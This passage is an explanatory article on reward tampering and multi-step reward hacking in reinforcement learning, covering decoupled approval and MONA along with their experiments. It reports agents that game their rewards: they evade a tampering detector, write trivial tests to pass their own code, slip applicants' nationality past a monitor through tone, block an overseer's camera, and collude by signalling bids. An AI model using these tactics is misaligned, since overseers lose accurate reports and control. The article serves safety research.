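where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate and f is the trainer's feedback. With f equal to the advantage, this is a standard method for increasing the expected return, and it converges to a policy that no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that also credits earlier actions with later feedback. Later advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy, so on average they add nothing to the credit for an earlier action.

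MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The trainer could not see the image features the robot based its decisions on. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget them. In one case, the robot had learned to stay still near a ball after a lot of praise. A single reward for staying still then made it drive off, because the reward was smaller than TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and TAMER lowered the estimate. One of the researchers did all the training, so this was more a demonstration than a controlled comparison.

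Arthur could repeat TAMER's mistake because it also predicts ratings. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 1 and 2, and each is rated relative to what the agent usually does. While the agent usually takes the worst action, the middle one earns +1. Once it usually takes the best action, that action earns 0. An agent that mixes old and new ratings could conclude that the middle action is better. To avoid this, Arthur would need to predict how Hugh would rate all three actions now, compared with the same baseline.

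### Decoupled approval

Even a perfect rating can be altered before it reaches the agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied this problem at DeepMind, two years before Uesato's work on grade-school mathematics. Their solution is to ask for a rating of one action while taking another. At each step, the agent:

1. samples an action a from its policy and takes it, which leads to a new state s′;
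2. samples a second action k, the *query*, independently from the same policy;
3. receives a rating of k in the original state s, which the new state may have corrupted;
4. makes k more likely if the rating is high and less likely if it is low.

In ordinary approval training, k and a are the same action, so an action that corrupts ratings raises its own.

Suppose the robot can clean, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper with the rating device, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, cleaning earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the robot learns to tamper. With decoupling, tampering adds 10 to the rating regardless of which action the query was about. If the robot tampers half the time, queries about cleaning average 1 + 5 = 6 and queries about tampering average 0 + 5 = 5. The average for cleaning is higher by 1 however often the robot tampers.

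The general proof is short. Write δ(s,k) for the true approval and c for the amount that the new state adds. The average update is

E[(δ(s,k) + c) × ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) × ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The two factors in the last term separate because the query is independent of the action that caused the corruption. The second factor is zero because the query probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. This leaves the update the agent would have received without any corruption. The update credits each query only with its own rating, so the agent also has no reason to set up tampering for later.

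Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning, but only with a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, the method can still converge on tampering.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires an overseer who knows the environment well enough to give the highest rating to the action that is best in the long run. It also requires the corruption to add the same amount to the rating for every query. Some restriction on corruption is unavoidable, because an agent that overwrote every rating with the same number would have nothing to learn from.

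Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Suppose an honest overseer rates cleaning 0.9 and manipulation 0.1, but a manipulated one rates cleaning 0 and manipulation 1. If the robot manipulates the overseer with probability p, the average ratings are

cleaning: 0.9 × (1 − p)

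manipulation: 0.1 × (1 − p) + p

Cleaning has the higher average when p is below 4/9, or about 44%, so a robot that rarely manipulates at first will learn to do it even less. Above 44%, training makes manipulation more common. Ordinary approval training would favour manipulation at any p, since it compares 0.9 with 1. Uesato and colleagues suggest that this weaker kind of guarantee might hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to later work.

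### Testing decoupled approval

The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

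The approval came from a network's action values rather than a person's ratings. The network had already learned the task from true rewards, so the approval reflected each action's expected future rewards, but it did not account for tampering.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
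| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval with a discount factor of 0, before decoupling was added. Those agents still threw the blocks they came across while collecting apples, but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With the policy-gradient method, the rate fell to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

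The detector had caught every episode in which an earlier agent tampered. The agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't rely on recognising tampering, so the agent had no detector to evade.

The results are averages of only two training runs per method, although the runs mostly agreed closely. They also don't show whether people could supply such approval. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupling may make this harder, because a person has to imagine what would have followed from an action the agent never took. Ideally, approval should also reflect what the agent will really do next, but the network in the experiment assumed that the agent would act perfectly afterwards.

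Decoupling protects a rating on its way to the agent, but it can't correct the overseer's mistakes. If Hugh wrongly believes that shutting the camera cleans the room, the robot will learn to shut it. People also find it easier to rate a large action, such as the instruction "tidy the office", than a single motor movement, but a large action can set off a long series of movements that could include tampering.

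## Optimizing one step at a time with far-sighted approval

Christiano's proposal gives an agent a rule for choosing its actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), and tried it on language models. MONA credits each action only with its own reward, but that reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

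The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. For example, a robot might shut its camera, then spill something and clean it up unseen. Neither shutting the camera nor spilling earns anything by itself. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so one reply in a conversation usually counts as one step.

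Hacks that take several steps are harder to catch. The early steps can damage the overseer's means of judging the later ones, or lead to situations that nobody has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. The reward in Go is exactly right, so a baffling move that wins must be good. But if the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high return could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

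Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice bad behaviour. MONA is meant for cases where they wouldn't notice it. Training with MONA avoids teaching the agent exploits that look strange to its overseers, but it also gives up good strategies that look just as strange, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

### One step of reward plus approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which includes every later reward in the episode. MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds the approval:

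rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a)

The immediate reward rᴵ can be whatever reward the designer was already using. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. Dropping the later rewards is the same as setting the discount factor to 0.

To train a network this way, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent act for a full episode and then split the record into one-step episodes. They add the approval to each reward, unless the reward already includes it, and apply the usual update. A reward at the fifth step therefore doesn't make the agent's action at the first step any more likely.

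In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways training can produce foresight. In ordinary training, foresight comes from optimization. The agent stumbles on actions that lead to reward later, and training reinforces them whether or not anyone understands why they work. In MONA, foresight comes from the reward, so training reinforces an action for its later benefits only if the overseer predicted them. The overseer can put a lot of work into this prediction, for example by asking the agent to explain itself or by having a team study the proposal, but must not check what the action led to.

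Shah points out in the discussion below the post that giving feedback on each step and not passing later rewards back to earlier steps are separate choices. Uesato and colleagues did both in their work on grade-school mathematics when they trained on one step at a time. A designer can instead score every step and then let ordinary training add up the scores.

### Which later states the agent has an incentive to control

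Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between the two methods as a theorem about incentives, using a framework from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). Its diagrams have arrows from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it can change its utility by influencing X. For instance, a system that chooses posts for a user may earn clicks because the user likes the posts, or because the posts change the user's opinions in a way that leads to more clicks. The second route can give the system an incentive to change the user's opinions.

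Everitt and colleagues prove that if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node, the agent has an incentive to control X in at least some environments that fit the diagram. They also prove that without such a path, the agent has no incentive to control X in any environment that fits the diagram.

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper applies this test to an action aᵢ, where sᵢ is the state the action directly produces and T is the last step:

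| How training credits the action | States the agent may have an incentive to control | Rewards it may have an incentive to control |
|---|---|---|
| With all rewards in the episode | sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, …, s_T | rᵢ, rᵢ₊₁, …, r_T |
| With one step of reward and approval | sᵢ only | rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ only |

The proof just follows the arrows. In ordinary training, every later reward rⱼ counts as utility for aᵢ, and a path leads to it through all the states in between:

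aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

In MONA, only rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ count as utility for aᵢ, and both depend on sᵢ. Later states still depend on aᵢ, but no arrow leads from them to rᵢᴵ or rᵢᴬ.

The theorem holds even for a robot that knows a shut camera would let it collect more reward tomorrow, because training gives it no credit today for tomorrow's reward. The overseer also doesn't have to recognise the trick, which is the main advantage over changing the reward after the fact.

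However, the agent still has an incentive to control rᵢᴬ, so it can gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The proof also assumes that no arrows run from later states to the approval, and an overseer who waited to see those states before giving approval would add such arrows. The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained network pursues. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could carry out a multi-step hack that reinforcement learning never encouraged, for example because of a character it acquired earlier in training.

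### How good the policy can be

Two further results describe what a one-step learner can achieve with good approval. In the first, the approval is *ideal*, meaning that it equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy. With discounting, the agent then chooses the action that maximizes

rᴵ(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)] = Q*(s,a)

This is the best action by definition, so MONA finds an optimal policy. Shaping with V* as the potential makes a myopic agent choose the same action.

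The second result replaces the best policy with some expert policy π, which may be far from optimal. If the approval is the value of the next state under π, the agent picks the action with the highest Q_π(s,a). By the policy improvement theorem, its return from every state is at least as high as the expert's, while perfect imitation would only match the expert. An agent gets the same single round of improvement by always taking the action with the highest advantage over a reference policy.

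Both results measure success by rᴵ. If rᴵ doesn't account for hidden messes, the "optimal" policy won't either. Full-episode training will usually collect more of this reward than MONA does, and Farquhar and colleagues accept the lower reward to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks.

The results also show that one-step training can still produce far-sighted behaviour. Let M(s,a) be any combined score of reward and approval. If an agent were trained on full episodes with the reward M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′), its optimal action value would be M, so its best actions would be the same as the one-step agent's. An overseer who rated actions by how well they served a harmful long-term plan would therefore train an agent to carry out that plan. MONA changes where the plan has to come from and which rewards the agent can benefit from tampering with.

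### One step in the room

In the room with one mess and one camera, suppose the designer again subtracts 1 for each step that ends with a mess in view. The overseer adds a forecast of the later penalties, assuming the robot will do its job from the next step on. If the mess is still there, the robot will have to clean it one step later, which adds 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 to the forecast.

| First action | Immediate reward | Overseer's forecast | Total |
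|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Shut the camera | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Wait with the camera open | −1 | −0.18 | −1.18 |

Cleaning scores higher than shutting the camera, but only by 0.03. The margin is small because the forecast covers only later steps. The mess is still on the floor at the end of the present step, which should incur a penalty of 1, but the shut camera hides the mess and nobody adds the penalty back. If the overseer thought the mess had more than a one-in-six chance of disappearing by itself, shutting the camera would score higher. If the overseer counted the hidden mess in the approval, shutting the camera would total −1.23, and cleaning would lead by 1.03.

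The same omission does more harm if the camera is already shut, perhaps after a power cut. Cleaning still scores −0.2. Waiting scores −0.18, because no mess is in view to penalize now and the overseer predicts that the robot will clean at the next step. The robot therefore waits. The overseer makes the same prediction at every step, so the robot never cleans, and its true return is −10. Counting the hidden mess would fix this too, because waiting would then score −1.18.

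The forecast also has to be based on the right behaviour. Ideal approval for the penalty on messes in view would favour shutting the camera, just as a shaping potential computed from that penalty did. Approval based on an "expert" who only waits with the camera open would also favour shutting it. The robot then shuts the camera and gets a better measured return than the expert's −10, as the theorem guarantees, but its true return is −10.05, slightly worse than the expert's.

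A variant of the example shows that even with good step rewards, a robot can learn to make messes unless it is trained to optimize one step at a time. In this variant, the designer also gives a reward of 1 for each mess removed, and the overseer gives the original forecasts at every step. Ordinary training adds up all these rewards, so the robot can get a return of about 3.06 by cleaning the mess, shutting the camera, and then repeatedly spilling and cleaning where nobody can see. Cleaning once and waiting returns only 0.8. One-step training uses the same rewards but optimizes each step separately. A robot on a clean floor then compares 0 for waiting with −0.05 for shutting the camera and −1.18 for spilling in view, so it waits. Even with the camera shut, spilling scores −0.18.

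### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison in their main experiments. In each environment, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same step rewards, but only the ordinary agent's training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

The first environment models work in which an agent helps define how people will judge it. In the first step, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. In the second step, it writes code to solve the problem. Another copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, gives each test a score of 1 if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. This score is the approval, and it deliberately leaves out how much of the problem the tests cover. The reward for the code is the share of the agent's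 own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score.

The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. This left room for the model to improve during training, although they suspect that it also affected what the model tried.

For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both agents became better programmers, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower by then. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word in a string, all its test inputs were single words or empty, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was openly exploiting the reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned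 its input unchanged. Later it submitted code that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list with a one-line call to Python's sorting function.

Each of the ten repeated tests was valid and correct, so the test score did not discourage the ordinary agent from repeating them. The length penalty probably made the hack more attractive, because trivial tests allow very short code. For a typical answer, the penalty was between 0.2 and 1.0, as much as the tests could be worth.

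Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent had the higher measured return, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of high-quality tests not used in training. A designer who saw only the measured return would have chosen the wrong agent. Both agents tried the hack during training, but MONA gave no extra reward at the first step for writing easy tests, so training didn't reinforce the hack.

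### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the second environment, the agent must judge invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, even though that information would help it. It reads an application and writes a summary that should leave out nationality, then accepts or rejects the application after seeing only its own summary. It earns 1 if its decision matches the data and −1 otherwise. A monitor, again an unchanging copy of the model, reads the summary and subtracts up to 1 if it mentions or hints at nationality.

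The researchers built a bias into the data. An applicant whose income exceeds their expenses should get the loan in 70% of cases, but nationality always predicts the right answer, which is to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and a higher score suggests that it has broken the rule.

The ordinary agent came close to a perfect score, far above the MONA agent's score of about 0.4. The monitor found almost nothing in either agent's summaries, with average penalties below 0.002. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same correct answer. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly moved. The ordinary agent had passed the forbidden information to its later decision without the monitor detecting it.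 All five runs of each method showed this pattern.

Early in ordinary training, the hack is a single-step one, in which the agent learns to write summaries that would sway any reader. Later, the agent's summaries and decisions adapt to each other. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. The copy used the early summaries nearly as well as the agent did, but the agent did much better than the copy later in training.

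In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward *for* mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that this shaped what it tried.

The penalty therefore can't have taught the agent to conceal the information, and the approval in this experiment had almost no effect on either agent. The MONA agent behaved well because the reward for the loan decision never reached the summary, so the loan study is good evidence for the one-step limit but provides little evidence about far-sighted approval.

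### A grid with a camera the agent can block

The third environment comes from *A toy model of the control problem*, a 2015 post by Stuart Armstrong. A robot is supposed to push one block into a hole, and a second agent watches through a camera and switches the robot off when it sees a block there. The robot receives its reward with probability 0.99 for one block and 0.9999 for two, so it gains slightly by pushing in as many as it can. To do this, it first pushes a block in front of the camera.

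Farquhar and colleagues use a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends after 50 moves, or as soon as the camera detects a box entering the hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the true reward for the second is −1, but the agent never receives that reward.

The researchers computed the best policy under the true reward and used its value function as the approval, to represent an overseer who knows exactly how to do the job. The one-step agent pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that received the same rewards and approval but optimized over long enough stretches of the episode learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. The one-step agent needed the approval because a box takes several moves to reach the hole and only the last move is rewarded. Without approval, an agent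 had to look further ahead to solve the task at all.

The researchers calculated these policies exactly, from a table of states. They got the same contrast when they trained neural networks. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the hacking rate in the released data from those runs was 91.5% for ordinary training and 0.0% for MONA.

To test whether MONA helped only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started one set of runs from a network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to teach an untrained network. Since this agent already used the hack, the change must have come from the incentives.

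### An auction with no clear result

Farquhar and colleagues also report an environment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for every auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. In every episode, each agent had the higher limit in exactly half the auctions. The researchers expected MONA agents to bid up to their limits, because they would learn from one auction at a time. They expected ordinary agents to collude by letting whichever had the higher limit win for a penny.

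The ordinary agents did try colluding. Some told each other their limits, and some signalled a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001 and a low limit with 0.01. Their rewards rose when they did this, but the arrangements never lasted, and both kinds of agent ended up bidding to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training setup, which had long episodes and two agents learning at once.

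We can't conclude anything about MONA from this, since there was no lasting hack for it to prevent. But it does show that ordinary training can miss a profitable multi-step hack, which matters for reading the other results because the researchers designed those environments to make hacks easy to find and measure. Those experiments show that MONA removes such hacks when ordinary training learns them, but not how often it would do so in realistic work.

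### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA doesn't stop an agent from taking a single action that earns more reward than it should. In the programming environment, some MONA agents read their own tests in the second step and wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. This wasn't the best strategy under the final reward, but only because the researchers penalised long code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists hard-coded answers among the common ways agents cheat on software tests, along with copying reference solutions and exploiting quirks of the test environment. Telling users what they want to hear is another hack that takes only one reply.

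Farquhar and colleagues still regard replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones as progress. They argue that a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its overseer, and that the designer can keep steps small enough to limit the damage each can do. The argument is convincing for a line of code or a click on a web page, but weaker for an action such as sending a program to run on another computer, which takes one step and may have effects for weeks.

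Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that multi-step hacks won't happen, because each step towards one might be the step that looks best to the overseer. Suppose the overseer in the room approves of shutting the camera because it saves electricity. The robot shuts it for that reason, with no plan to hide anything. It then faces a mess that no longer counts against it, and waiting beats cleaning by 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues consider hacks found by accident much less dangerous than hacks an agent has searched for, because few long sequences of actions produce a result that looks good but isn't. In the room, though, the sequence is only two steps long, and an overseer who forgot about the hidden mess once would probably forget it again.

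## Choosing the horizon and the source of approval

MONA credits each action with one step of reward, plus approval from an overseer who hasn't seen what the action led to. With a longer horizon, training can find useful strategies that the overseer didn't think of. Approval can also be more accurate when it's based on results instead of a forecast. But either change can bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

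### Crediting several steps at a time

Farquhar and colleagues describe a family of methods between MONA and ordinary training. The agent chooses its next action to maximize the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(M−1) r_M + approval at the end of step M

where r₁ to r_M are the immediate rewards for the next M steps, and M is the optimization horizon. M = 1 is MONA. If M covers the rest of the episode, this is ordinary training.

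Wu and colleagues shortened the horizon of their tool-choosing agents by lowering the discount factor, which gives later rewards gradually less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight. With γ = 1 and M = 5, the next five rewards count in full and a reward ten steps away doesn't count.

Rewards beyond the cut-off can still affect the agent's choices indirectly. With M = 2, the value of today's action depends on what the agent will do tomorrow, and training shapes tomorrow's action using the reward from the day after, which is outside today's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this effect hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimizing for the later reward directly.

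They varied the horizon M in the grid where an agent can block a camera, and added random errors to the approval. Longer horizons again led to more hacking, but the larger the errors, the longer the horizon an agent needed to do the job well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

When the errors in the approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a whole box, agents hacked more than agents that received no approval. Random errors can make a step towards a hack look good, while an agent without approval has to find the hack from the rewards alone.

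In another version of the grid, the boxes were partly transparent, so the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, it learned to hack only at longer horizons. The range of safe horizons depends on how many steps the hack takes. A designer who doesn't know what the hack is won't know this number, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

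In the room with one mess and one camera, a long horizon can be unsafe even with a perfect overseer. Suppose the reward penalizes only messes in view, but at the end of each M-step stretch the overseer also penalizes any hidden mess and correctly forecasts the cost of cleaning it. Cleaning at once scores −0.2 at every horizon. These are the best scores the robot can get if it starts by shutting the camera:

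| Horizon | Best plan after shutting the camera | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, because the stretch is over | −1.23 |
| 2 | Clean | −0.230 |
| 3 | Wait once, then clean | −0.212 |
| 4 | Wait twice, then clean | −0.196 |

Discounting reduces the reward the robot loses by cleaning if it cleans later, and the shut camera doesn't record the mess in the meantime. At M = 4, this reduction is larger than the 0.05 penalty for shutting the camera, so the robot shuts it. If the robot replans at every step, it always plans to clean four steps later, so it never cleans, and its true return is −10.05. The overseer's penalty never deters it, because every plan it makes ends with a clean floor.

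A longer horizon can also give a worse return even when the rewards are correct. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two three-step paths. It gets a total of 91 if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path would produce this result. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and goes up. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and goes down. A three-step agent compares 91 with −91 and goes up. So a drop in performance when a designer lengthens the horizon doesn't show that a still longer horizon would be worse.

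Choosing the step size is closely related to choosing M, since larger steps let each reward cover more of the work. Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than the step the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. That step could be long for a weak agent, but they expect it could be very short for an agent much more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

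A step can also contain a lot of thinking. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea. In a single step, the AI might brainstorm for five hours with no access to people or the live internet, then propose sending an email. An auditor judges a small fraction of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each judgment affects only the work done since the previous proposal. This saves the auditor a lot of work, but the auditor may know nothing about the thinking that led to the email.

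### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves the action if it would help them. This rules out most hacks but also any plan the overseer couldn't carry out.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, so this allows more strategies. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and used approval of this kind in their main experiments.
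3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward they get.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the consequences.
6. The overseer lets the real episode play out and calculates the same credit that ordinary training would give. This removes all the protection that MONA offers.

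A more powerful predictor can recognise good plans that the overseer would miss, but it may also recognise hacks without revealing them to the overseer. In the loan experiment, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality. They would correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

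If the overseer finishes the task, the agent can't benefit from a hack that the overseer would never complete. But it can benefit from one that the overseer completes by accident, so it has an incentive to steer the overseer towards that hack. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, training can still teach it any hack that works there. This excludes only hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out.

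The room shows how approval based on results can fail. Suppose a fixed program takes over after the robot's first action and cleans only if the camera shows a mess. The approval is the discounted sum of the rewards this program receives, as measured by the camera. The table compares the resulting scores with those from an overseer who counts a hidden mess:

| First action | Score with the overseer's forecast | Score with results measured by the camera |
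|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shut the camera | −1.23 | −0.05 |
| Wait with the camera open | −1.18 | −1.18 |

Shutting the camera again scores highest, even though training still credits the robot with only one step. The program receives a dark frame and does nothing, and the camera records no penalties. The fault lies in how the designer measures the results. If somebody inspected the floor after each step, shutting the camera would score −10.05, because the program would leave the mess there forever. But a designer who could inspect the floor that often could use an outcome reward from the start.

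Information about results can prevent other exploits. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers the simulated outcome of an AI's action before they rate it, to discourage replies that tell people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but would rather keep outcomes out of the approval and use other methods against such single-step hacks, because judging actions by their outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks.

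### Approval from a frozen model's decisions

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary of each application to a frozen model, one that doesn't change during training. That model made its own loan decision, and the approval for the summary depended on whether the decision matched the data.

With this approval, the agent had no reason to coordinate with its own later decision, but it could still get more reward by influencing the frozen model. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model based its decisions on that tone. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality in each application, as they had before.

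An example from ordinary training shows how small the differences in tone can be. A Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and had expenses of $61,113. In its summary, the agent described this as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed the applicant to an English woman and nothing else, the agent wrote that the expenses left "very little disposable income" and that the margin needed careful consideration. Neither summary mentioned nationality.

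The agent found this hack even though training never passed the reward for its own loan decision back to the summary. A one-step horizon therefore isn't enough if the approval includes the result of a later step. Freezing the model that takes the later step doesn't help either, because the agent can more easily learn to influence a model that never changes.

### Approval learned from examples

The approval in the camera grid came from an exact calculation of the best policy, which no real overseer could provide. In March 2026, Heath tried replacing it with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers, trained on sample runs, estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the probability of hacking, given the agent's situation, its action and the time. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

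| Training | Runs with hacking | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows average ten of Farquhar and colleagues' original training runs, each about a million steps long. The last row comes from a single training run of 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 episodes of the maximum length. The agent's average true return in that run was −0.363. An agent that uses all 50 moves without pushing a box in gets −0.5, so this agent had learned very little.

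As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The classifiers may have been too weak to teach it any consistent behaviour, good or bad. Heath also tried other versions of the learned approval, with training runs of 768 to 3,072 steps, and none produced much hacking. But most of these were single runs too, and all were far shorter than the runs in which agents learned to hack under ordinary training. The pilot therefore gives almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Longer training might produce a capable agent that behaves well, or one that hacks.

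The classifiers also needed examples of hacking. A program can label these automatically in a small grid, but MONA is meant for situations where people may not recognise the hacks and so could not label them.

### Good actions that nobody would approve

An agent trained by an accurate but limited overseer could miss good moves like AlphaGo's move 37. Expert players said that if they had made the moves AlphaGo tends to make, "our teachers would slap our wrists". If such experts had scored each move in advance, training would have discouraged move 37.

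One-step training can produce good results that are hard to foresee. Suppose an agent has to find two factors of a very large number. The overseer can't predict which factors will work, but can check an answer with one multiplication. If the agent searches and submits an answer in a single step, the immediate reward can depend on that check. By contrast, the value of AlphaGo's move 37 only became clear over many later moves. One-step training loses strategies like this, where the early steps don't look useful and the benefit comes several steps later.

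The dispute about this drawback is older than MONA. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. Critics object that the overseer has to do the hardest part of the agent's job. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody knows yet whether it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the designer can wait for the reply and reward the agent then, and training will pass the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email without the reply, so they need to understand in advance every mechanism they want the agent to use.

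Defenders reply that when consequences are decades away, somebody has to predict them anyway. They also hope to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example through amplification. The agent could then do better than any unaided person without having to surpass its overseer. The objection still applies to tasks such as Go, where the outcome arrives quickly and no available overseer plays well enough.

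Critics also doubt that losing capability makes the agent much safer. If an agent's job is to collect berries, a reward for berries can encourage it to seize money and power to collect more. An overseer who approves whatever leads to more berries would encourage the same thing. Defenders reply that the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent take a step towards seizing power. Critics answer that a designer who can recognise such a step can penalise it in ordinary training too.

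Much of this disagreement is about how people judge actions. If people can judge an action only by predicting and rating its consequences, approval is a less accurate version of an outcome reward. But people also reject some actions by rule or habit, without predicting the consequences. A person approving single moves would probably have objected to a bicycle that kept turning away from its goal, even without noticing that the reward favoured circles.

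In the MONA experiments, a short horizon prevented the hacks without the overseer having to recognise a bad step, which answers part of the criticism.

They don't answer a further objection about manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the whole book includes propaganda that would sway the overseer. To judge the first paragraph well, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence them before the agent has written it. But an overseer who imagines plans only vaguely can't reward a good plan that depends on details, such as a rocket design that will need one particular bolt months later.

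The loan experiment with the frozen model supports the first half of this argument, since approval that depended on the details of a later decision restored the hack. The second half is less certain. In the programming task, the approval ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, and the agent still became a better programmer. But that task had only two steps, and the second had its own reward. Building a rocket would require useful approval for thousands of steps whose value might not be clear until the end.

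### What the overseer doesn't know about the work

Byrnes agrees that myopic training with careful audits would avoid reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power that happen to improve the agent's results. But Byrnes thinks this approach could leave the AI unable to do anything significant, partly because it would lose strategies like move 37.

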